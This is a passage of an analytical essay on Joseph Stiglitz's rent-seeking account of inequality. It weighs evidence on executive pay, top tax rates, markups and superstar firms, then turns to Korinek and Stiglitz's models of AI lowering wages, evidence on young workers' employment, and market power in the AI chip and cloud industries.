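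Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh make a stronger case for talent in the same issue. They start from Sherwin Rosen's 1981 theory of superstars, in which technology lets the most talented people work on a larger scale. If the best candidate for chief executive would make a company worth 0.1 percent more than the next-best candidate would, the difference is $1 million at a company worth $1 billion and $20 million at one worth $20 billion. Pay can therefore rise greatly even though nobody has become more skilled, which answers Stiglitz's doubt about executives' productivity. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier, who built a model of this kind, attribute the rise in executive pay to the growth of large American firms, whose typical market value rose four- to sevenfold between 1980 and 2003.

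Kaplan and Rauh's main evidence is that many occupations shared in the gains. If weak boards were to blame, executives of public companies should have done better than other high earners. Yet the average profit per partner at the top 50 law firms rose from $0.7 million in 1994 to almost $1.6 million in 2010, and the best-paid basketball players earned 3.3 times as much in 2009 as in 1993. In every year from 2004, the 25 best-paid hedge fund managers together earned more than all the chief executives in the S&P 500. Executives of closely held businesses, who largely answer to themselves, increased their share of the income of the top 0.1 percent from 9 percent in 1979 to 22 percent in 2005, while the share of salaried executives fell from 38 to 20 percent. (Nine of those 13 points came between 1979 and 1993, so the tax reform of 1986 probably explains some of them.)

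Bivens and Mishel reply that executives and financiers account for 58 percent of the growth in the top 1 percent's share, so rents in these two groups would explain much of it. These rents can also raise pay elsewhere, because a hospital or law firm that competes with banks for able graduates has to pay more, even if its own market is competitive. Bivens and Mishel also dispute Kaplan's claim that chief executives merely kept pace with other high earners. Chief executives at large firms earned 1.14 times the average income of the top 0.1 percent of households in 1989 and 2.06 times in 2010. Kaplan and Rauh call the ratio stable, which is true from 1997 on, but most of the increase came just before then.

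Bivens and Mishel cite evidence that an executive's pay rises by only about 0.4 percent when the firm is 1 percent larger. This is only weak evidence against Gabaix and Landier's model, in which pay also depends on the size of the other firms that might hire the executive. Historical evidence from Carola Frydman and Raven Saks is a stronger objection. They found a strong link between executive pay and the average size of firms only in the 1980s and 1990s. In the other decades of their data, which go back to 1936, size accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in pay.

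Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "rent". Bivens and Mishel use the word as economists do, for pay above what a person would need to do the job, and they count the incomes in Gabaix and Landier's model as rents. A basketball player who would play for a tenth of his salary earns a large rent in this sense without taking anything from anybody. That is enough to support their view that governments could tax top incomes heavily with little harm to the economy, but Stiglitz's average-wage argument requires more. He has to show that top earners take more than they add to output, because pay that equals what a star adds belongs in the average wage, however much of it is rent.

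Mankiw doubts that they do, and argues that people who contribute more deserve more. Folbre (2016), in *Just Deserts*, replies that people in a complex economy produce things together, so nobody can accurately measure each person's contribution. Her objection also applies to Stiglitz, who can't measure an executive's contribution either, so both sides have to rely on indirect evidence.

### Countries with similar technology

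Stiglitz draws some of his evidence from comparing rich countries, which share technologies but not policies. Alvaredo and colleagues report that between 1980 and 2007 the top 1 percent's share of income rose by about 135 percent in the United States and Britain, 105 percent in Australia and 76 percent in Canada. In continental Europe and Japan it remained close to its level of the late 1940s.

But Stiglitz also reports that inequality rose in 17 of 22 countries in the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies. The 17 include Sweden and Germany, so the increase was not confined to countries with weak unions and low taxes. This suggests a common cause. Technology is an obvious candidate, but so are trade and deregulation, which many governments adopted at about the same time. The OECD figures cover the whole population, so they don't contradict the comparison of top shares. A common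 cause may have raised inequality in most of these countries, while national rules determined how far the richest pulled ahead.

Kaplan and Rauh answer that countries such as France and Sweden use new technologies but develop fewer of the most profitable ones, partly because taxes and regulation lead innovators and financiers to move to Silicon Valley and London. That may explain some of the American lead. It also implies that policy strongly affects where top incomes arise, which is close to Stiglitz's view.

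Alvaredo and colleagues find that, across 18 rich countries, the top 1 percent's share of income rose most where governments cut top income tax rates most. The top American rate fell by 47 percentage points from the early 1960s, and the top 1 percent's share rose by 10 points. Germany, Spain and Switzerland made no large cuts and had no such rise. If lower taxes had led top earners to work harder, the countries that cut them should have grown faster, but they did not.

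Bargaining fits this pattern better. An executive who talks the board into another $1 million keeps $300,000 at a tax rate of 70 percent and $720,000 at 28 percent, the American top rate after the 1986 reform. This is also the best answer to Mankiw's point about the 1970s, because people may seek rents more when they can keep more of them. The evidence isn't conclusive. Alvaredo and colleagues call such comparisons fragile, and the governments that cut top rates also deregulated finance. The answer still matters for tax policy. Alvaredo and colleagues report that the top tax rate that raises the most revenue is 57 percent if lower taxes only make people work more, and 83 percent if three fifths of the response is harder bargaining.

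### How rents become wealth

Stiglitz extends the argument from pay to property with his wealth residual, the part of wealth that saving does not explain. On his figures for saving and growth, the ratio of wealth to income should have fallen from about 4.0 to about 2.6 over 40 years. The fall would have started at about 1.5 percent a year and slowed as the ratio shrank, because the same saving would be larger relative to the remaining wealth. The ratio actually rose to about 4.6, which leaves a residual of roughly two years of national income. Stiglitz grants that ordinary accumulation accounts for half to three quarters of the increase in the value of American wealth.

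Rents can fill the gap because people buy and sell the right to receive them. Suppose that firms gain market power and that 1 percent of national income moves permanently from workers to owners. If investors discount the additional profit at 1.5 percent a year, the owners' shares gain

0.01/0.015 = 0.67 years of national income

A shift of about 3 percent of income would account for the whole residual.

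The result depends heavily on the discount rate, and 1.5 percent is very low for risky profits. It is more reasonable as the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate of profits. If investors pay $20 for each dollar of yearly profit, a shift of 1 percent of income adds only 0.2 years of income to wealth. Market power would then have to shift about 10 percent of national income to explain the residual, roughly as much as American corporations' entire after-tax profits. A fall in interest rates can also explain the residual, without any new rents. A plot of land that yields $1 a year is worth $33 at a discount rate of 3 percent and $67 at 1.5 percent. Stiglitz lists lower interest rates among the possible causes.

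Kanbur and Stiglitz, in a 2015 article, give two examples of wealth that adds nothing to production. When rich foreigners bid up seafront property on the French Riviera, its owners become wealthier but the coast produces no more. When a government implicitly promises to rescue banks, bank shares rise in value, but statisticians don't subtract the taxpayers' matching liability from national wealth. High executive pay should instead lower measured wealth, because the more of a company's profit its managers take, the less its shares are worth. High executive pay and a large wealth residual are therefore separate pieces of evidence, and a country could have either without the other.

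### Markups and superstar firms

In a 2017 talk, *Inequality, Stagnation, and Market Power*, Stiglitz tried to measure rents more directly. He divided national income into labour income, the return to productive capital, and rents. Labour's share has fallen and, according to the economist Simcha Barkai, so has productive capital's share, because the required return declined. The share of rents must therefore have risen. This method again calculates rents by subtraction, so overstating the fall in the cost of capital would also overstate rents.

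A more direct measure is the markup, the percentage by which a firm's price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. Jan De Loecker and Jan Eeckhout, whose early results Stiglitz cites, later estimated with Gabriel Unger that the average markup of American public companies rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. At those markups, something that costs $10 to produce would have sold for $12.10 in 1980 and $16.10 in 2016. The markup isn't all profit, because it also has to cover research, software and head offices. By the same estimates, average profits rose from about 1 percent of sales to 8 percent, a large increase but much smaller than the markups suggest. James Traina found that markups hardly rose if marketing and management count as costs of production.

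Technology might also have concentrated markets without help from politicians. Autor and four colleagues argued in 2020 that online shopping and large software systems let the most efficient firms, which they call superstar firms, win more of the market. If an efficient firm spends 40 percent of its revenue on wages, its only rival spends 70 percent, and the two have equal sales, wages make up 55 percent of the industry's revenue. If the efficient firm's share of sales grows to 80 percent, wages fall to 46 percent, although each firm still spends the same share of its own revenue on wages. Autor and his colleagues found that labour's share fell mainly through shifts of this kind, and that concentration rose most in industries with faster technological progress.

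Stiglitz says some market power may have grown naturally in industries where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. But he blames much of the increase on courts and regulators, who made it almost impossible to win a predatory pricing case and let dominant firms buy small potential competitors. He also argues that market power explains why corporations invest little despite high profits, since a monopolist that expands output lowers the price it can charge.

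Stiglitz's most persuasive example is American telecommunications. The technology is global and needs little labour, yet Americans pay much more than people in many other countries for worse service. The superstar account can't easily explain this, because firms that win customers through efficiency should not need to charge more. It better explains online retail, where large firms grew by keeping prices low. Both explanations can also apply to the same firm at different times, since a company may win its market with a better product and then keep it by buying start-ups that might become rivals. Technology would then have created its dominance and weak merger policy would have preserved it, and measuring its markup would not reveal how much of its profit was due to each.

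## Artificial intelligence

Stiglitz applies much of his older argument to artificial intelligence. In *スティグリッツ教授が説く2027年の課題｢テック独占は格差を広げる､AI暴走への規制が急務だ｣*, a Japanese interview of 3 December, 肥田 (2026) reports his view that big technology companies create large inequalities through market power, then use their money to buy politics and entrench that power. This is the cycle of rents and favourable rules he described in *The Price of Inequality*, applied to new companies. On The Inequality Podcast, apparently in 2025, he also accused AI companies and technology platforms of stealing knowledge from the news media that produce it. If he is right, part of their income comes from rent-seeking in the strict sense.

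Stiglitz expects AI to weaken workers too. In August 2023 he told *Scientific American* that AI could help employers and further reduce workers' bargaining power. He still thinks policy decides who gains. In Gioino's interview of 6 March, *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job* (2026), he complained that the "tech bros" who promote AI also want a smaller government, which would be less able to help displaced workers into new jobs. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *Progressive AI agenda required for a balance between winners, losers* (2026), he called for policies to balance AI's winners and losers.

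In 2015, Stiglitz argued that skilled workers have to manage the robots, so technology should raise the average wage. In his work with the economist Anton Korinek, technology has a different role, because machines can replace skilled workers too.

### How machines can lower wages

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) describes two ways an innovation raises inequality. The innovator earns a surplus, and the innovation changes the incomes of people who had no part in it.

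The surplus arises because many firms could use the same idea at once, but a patent or a trade secret lets its owner exclude them. Whatever the owner earns beyond the cost of innovating is rent. A company may keep this rent even without a patent. It has already paid for its research, so if a rival entered, it could cut its price to the cost of supplying one more unit. A potential rival knows it would then never recover its own research costs, so it stays out. If many equally able innovators can compete, the expected rent falls to zero, although a few still win enormous payoffs and most earn little.

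The effect on wages requires no market power at all. Let output be

Y = F(K, H + M)

where K is conventional equipment, H is human labour and M is machine labour, meaning robots or software that can do anything a worker does. Competition pays each unit of labour F_L, what one more unit adds to output. With constant returns to scale, the payments to equipment and labour use up the whole output. It follows that, when firms add a unit of machine labour,

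(H + M)·F_LL + K·F_KL = 0

Besides generating income itself, the new machine moves income from labour to the owners of equipment. Existing labour loses income as the wage falls, and the owners of equipment gain the same amount because equipment becomes scarcer relative to labour.

Suppose 100 workers use equipment worth $50 million, and output is proportional to the square root of the product of equipment and labour. Firms then install 21 robots, each as productive as a worker.

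| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $10,000,000 | $11,000,000 |
| Wage | $50,000 | $45,455 |
| Workers' total pay | $5,000,000 | $4,545,000 |
| Robots' earnings | – | $955,000 |
| Equipment's earnings | $5,000,000 | $5,500,000 |
| Return on equipment | 10% | 11% |

Output rises by a tenth and every worker loses 9 percent. (Equipment gains slightly more than the workers lose because each additional robot also lowers the earnings of the other robots.)

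### The average wage when machines can do everything

The average wage falls in this example even though nobody earns a monopoly profit. This is consistent with the average-wage result, which assumes that the return to capital stays the same, because here the return rises from 10 to 11 percent. If investors respond by adding equipment until the return falls back to 10 percent, the wage returns to $50,000. Korinek and Stiglitz describe this as the simplest case. Workers end up no poorer, though their share of total income shrinks toward zero as the number of robots grows.

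If robots are cheap enough, however, the return can't come back down. Suppose a robot never wears out and costs $125,000. At a return of 10 percent, it costs its user $12,500 a year and does the work of somebody paid $50,000. Firms will want to buy robots, and equipment for them to use, without limit. Their competition for funds pushes up the return until expanding is no longer profitable, which in this economy happens at 20 percent. A robot then costs $25,000 a year, and no worker can earn more than that. The wage has halved and the return to owners has doubled, even though competition is perfect.

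Wages also depend on the price of other equipment. If robots also made that equipment for a quarter of its old price, firms would use as much of it per worker as before and the wage would stay at $50,000. Robots can't make more land, however. Korinek and Stiglitz find that when production needs some input in fixed supply, real wages eventually fall and the owners of that input collect the gains. Even workers whose wages don't fall may be worse off if richer people outbid them for housing near the city centre.

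In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, published by the economic research institute INET, Korinek warns that the cost of machines could eventually hold wages below what people need to live on.

All this weakens an inference Stiglitz relied on in 2015, that a stagnant average wage in an economy with improving technology is a sign that somebody is collecting rents. If the average wage falls as AI spreads, cheap machines alone could explain the fall. His 2015 reply still has some force while firms need skilled people to run the machines, but it does not defend the inference permanently.

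### When the winners could compensate the losers

In the example, the owners of equipment gain $500,000 without doing anything new. A government could tax $455,000 of this windfall and give it to the workers. The workers would then be as well off as before, and the owners would still be better off. The tax need not discourage investment, because the equipment already exists. In practice, as Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge, the tax office would have to distinguish old equipment from new.

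Redistribution can also be too expensive. Suppose the robots only just pay for themselves, so the equipment owners' $500,000 is the only gain. If administration and avoidance used up more than 9 cents of each dollar, even redistributing the whole windfall would not cover the workers' losses, and workers would have good reason to oppose the robots.

Other market failures can make an innovation harmful even when transfers cost nothing. Korinek and Stiglitz cite the Great Depression as an example. In their account, better farming methods lowered crop prices and ruined many farmers, who could not borrow the money to move to the cities. The farmers also stopped buying manufactured goods, which hurt urban workers. Stiglitz repeated this account in the March 2026 interview with Gioino, adding that only the government's mobilisation for the Second World War moved people off the land.

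Korinek and Stiglitz defend compensating workers who lose from AI on grounds of efficiency as well as fairness. They argue that if people could have bought insurance against AI before knowing whether they would become workers or innovators, most would have bought it, and the innovators would now be paying out. No such market existed, partly because people cannot write contracts about something that has not been invented, so taxes and transfers take its place. This argument answers those who oppose redistribution because it interferes with an ideal market, since an ideal market would have included the insurance. A sceptic may still object that innovators owe nothing under a policy that was never sold.

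### Steering technological progress

Governments could influence which technologies companies develop. The case for doing so is that an innovation's profit to its owner can differ from its benefit to everyone else. An inventor has no reason to consider the wages that other people lose, and may profit largely by taking customers from rivals.

Suppose a company can develop either the robots in the example or an assistant that makes workers more productive. The robots raise output by $1 million, but workers lose $455,000, so owners gain $1,455,000. The assistant raises output by only $800,000, which workers and owners share equally, so owners prefer the robots. If the government can redistribute money freely, it should let them choose the robots and compensate the workers. If it can't, and if a dollar means twice as much to a worker as to an owner, the robots are worth $545,000 to society, measured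 in owners' dollars, and the assistant $1.2 million.

In the latest version of the theory, *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering does more good where the social safety net works less well. An innovation is better for workers if it complements their labour, if labour receives a large share of the income from making the affected goods, and if the workers who benefit are relatively poor. They also find that as machines devalue labour, the benefits of steering first increase, then decline once labour is worth too little to be a good way of distributing income. The best policy then shifts toward redistribution, and steering should aim more at human well-being than at the productivity of labour.

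Korinek's proposals for INET include lowering taxes on labour, which would remove one incentive to automate, and requiring applicants for public research money to assess the effects on workers. Daron Acemoglu wants something similar. IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) reports that he blames the shortage of tools that complement workers on the business models of large developers, which sell software to corporations and earn money from advertising.

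The two kinds of technology are hard to tell apart. In slides on an earlier version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) use Google Maps and the driverless-taxi company Waymo as examples. Waymo replaces drivers, but Google Maps also replaced the knowledge of streets that London taxi drivers spend years acquiring, which let many more people drive for a living. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb made this objection to steering in 2023. Automating a scarce skill hurts the people who have it and may help the much larger number who don't, so a government that discouraged all automation could end up protecting the better-paid group. Korinek and Stiglitz's criterion of relative income allows for this in principle, but to apply it an official would have to predict who will use a technology before anyone has built it.

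### Technology as a cause in its own right

In 2012 Stiglitz accepted that machines displaced some workers but argued that politics shaped the consequences. In his models with Korinek, wages can fall even without monopoly or lobbying. He also conceded on The Inequality Podcast that technology can matter more than public policy, in answer to a question about how AI affects the kinds of jobs people do.

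This changes the emphasis of his account of the past but does not contradict it. He was talking mainly about the shift to services, and he said that inequality may grow "without stronger government intervention". He kept the older explanation afterwards. Stiglitz (2026), in *Joseph Stiglitz*, an August interview with the German magazine *Surplus*, says that inequality rests on exploitation. A model of machines that can replace everyone also does little to explain why American incomes diverged in the 1980s.

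Policy plays a different role in Stiglitz's argument about AI. In 2012 he mostly blamed governments for creating rents, through weak competition law or generous patents, so they could reduce inequality by stopping. In the AI models, wages can fall even if the government creates no rents, and it has to tax, spend or steer technology to prevent this. The two arguments are consistent, but he can no longer claim that technology in a competitive economy always raises the average wage.

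### Young workers and the value of a degree

Skill-biased technological change favoured graduates, and AI may do the reverse. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that language models can affect more of the work in better-paid occupations than in worse-paid ones. If AI did reverse the pattern, it would reduce the relative demand for graduates (D in the supply-and-demand equation), and the college premium would fall. Stiglitz said in 2023 that routine white-collar jobs were at risk. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2021), in *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth*, had expected winner-takes-all dynamics to favour highly skilled people. Both could happen if a few specialists earn very high incomes while the premium falls for ordinary graduates.

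Several trials suggest that AI narrows differences between people in the same job. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Less skilled agents gained about 30 percent, and the best gained little. In experiments at three companies, software developers with an AI coding tool completed about 26 percent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. But when Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser, the stronger businesses improved and the weaker ones did worse.

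Trials of this kind measure the output of people who already have jobs. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to study who gets hired. In August 2025 they reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, and that young customer-service workers had also lost ground. In August 2026 they reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. The trials found the largest gains for beginners in software development and customer service. These findings are compatible, because a tool that makes beginners much faster may lead an employer to hire fewer of them.

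How much of this gap AI caused is uncertain, because interest rates rose and technology companies ended a hiring spree at about the same time. Comparisons within firms partly address this problem. Evidence from other countries is weaker. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, without a discernible fall in total employment. According to a November 2026 report by Head Topics, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

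Wages have changed less. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records and in 2025 found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Workers reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but only 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gain reached their pay. Stiglitz would expect this if workers have little bargaining power, but it could also be expected in the first two years of a new technology, before employers know which workers it has made more valuable. Gioino cites Bank of America economists who find that recent American productivity gains have gone largely to profits, but labour's share of income was falling long before chatbots.

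Balcazar raises a more political worry in *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too*. Because AI helps some workers and threatens others, he doubts they will unite to demand redistribution. Their failure to unite would weaken labour even if average wages did not fall.

Other economists expect broad gains. David Autor argued in 2024 that AI could let people without elite training do some of the work reserved for doctors, lawyers and engineers, which would rebuild middle-wage jobs. Jared Bernstein, formerly President Biden's chief economic adviser, told Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, that AI is likely to raise productivity significantly, perhaps transformationally, though he thinks the investment boom is probably a bubble. Joel Mokyr, a Nobel laureate who studies the history of technology, worries less about AI than about the institutions around it, according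 to Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn’t*, which puts him closer to Stiglitz than his optimism about technology might suggest. Autor's prediction fits the trials better than it fits the hiring figures. Bernstein's prediction concerns output, which can grow while wages fall, as in the robot example.

### Rents in the AI industry

Stiglitz's claim about market power is easiest to defend for chips. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, earned $72.9 billion of profit on $130.5 billion of revenue in its financial year to January 2025, a margin of 56 percent. Part of this profit is a return on years of research, and part may disappear as rivals catch up, but it is far more than the company needed to keep supplying chips. Cloud computing is also concentrated. According to Synergy Research Group, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a little over 60 percent of the world market in 2025. All three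 have invested in leading model developers.

Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2025 that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Competition surely contributed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a model of similar ability. DeepSeek entered the market despite the threat of price cuts, which keeps rivals out in Korinek and Stiglitz's account of a lasting monopoly.

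Falling prices don't prove that rents are small, since costs fell too. If a company's price drops by 90 percent while its cost drops by 95 percent, the ratio of price to cost doubles. But despite its early lead, OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. On this evidence, the rents have gone mainly to the owners of scarce chips, and users have received much of the benefit from better models.

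Stiglitz also fears that the profits will never arrive. Oral (2026), in *Stiglitz yapay zekâ balonu için uyardı servet birkaç elde toplanabilir*, a Turkish report from September, relays his warning that disappointed expectations could bring investor losses, unemployment and sharper inequality. In December he told 肥田 that data centres and other AI infrastructure had accounted for an estimated third to half of American growth in 2025, so a crash would hurt the whole economy. This fear is in tension with the fear of monopoly, because strong competition between AI companies is one of the most likely reasons profits would disappoint. Both fears could come true if a crash bankrupts the weaker companies and leaves a few survivors free to raise prices. Open-weight models would limit those price rises, since people can keep using a model they have already downloaded after its developer fails.
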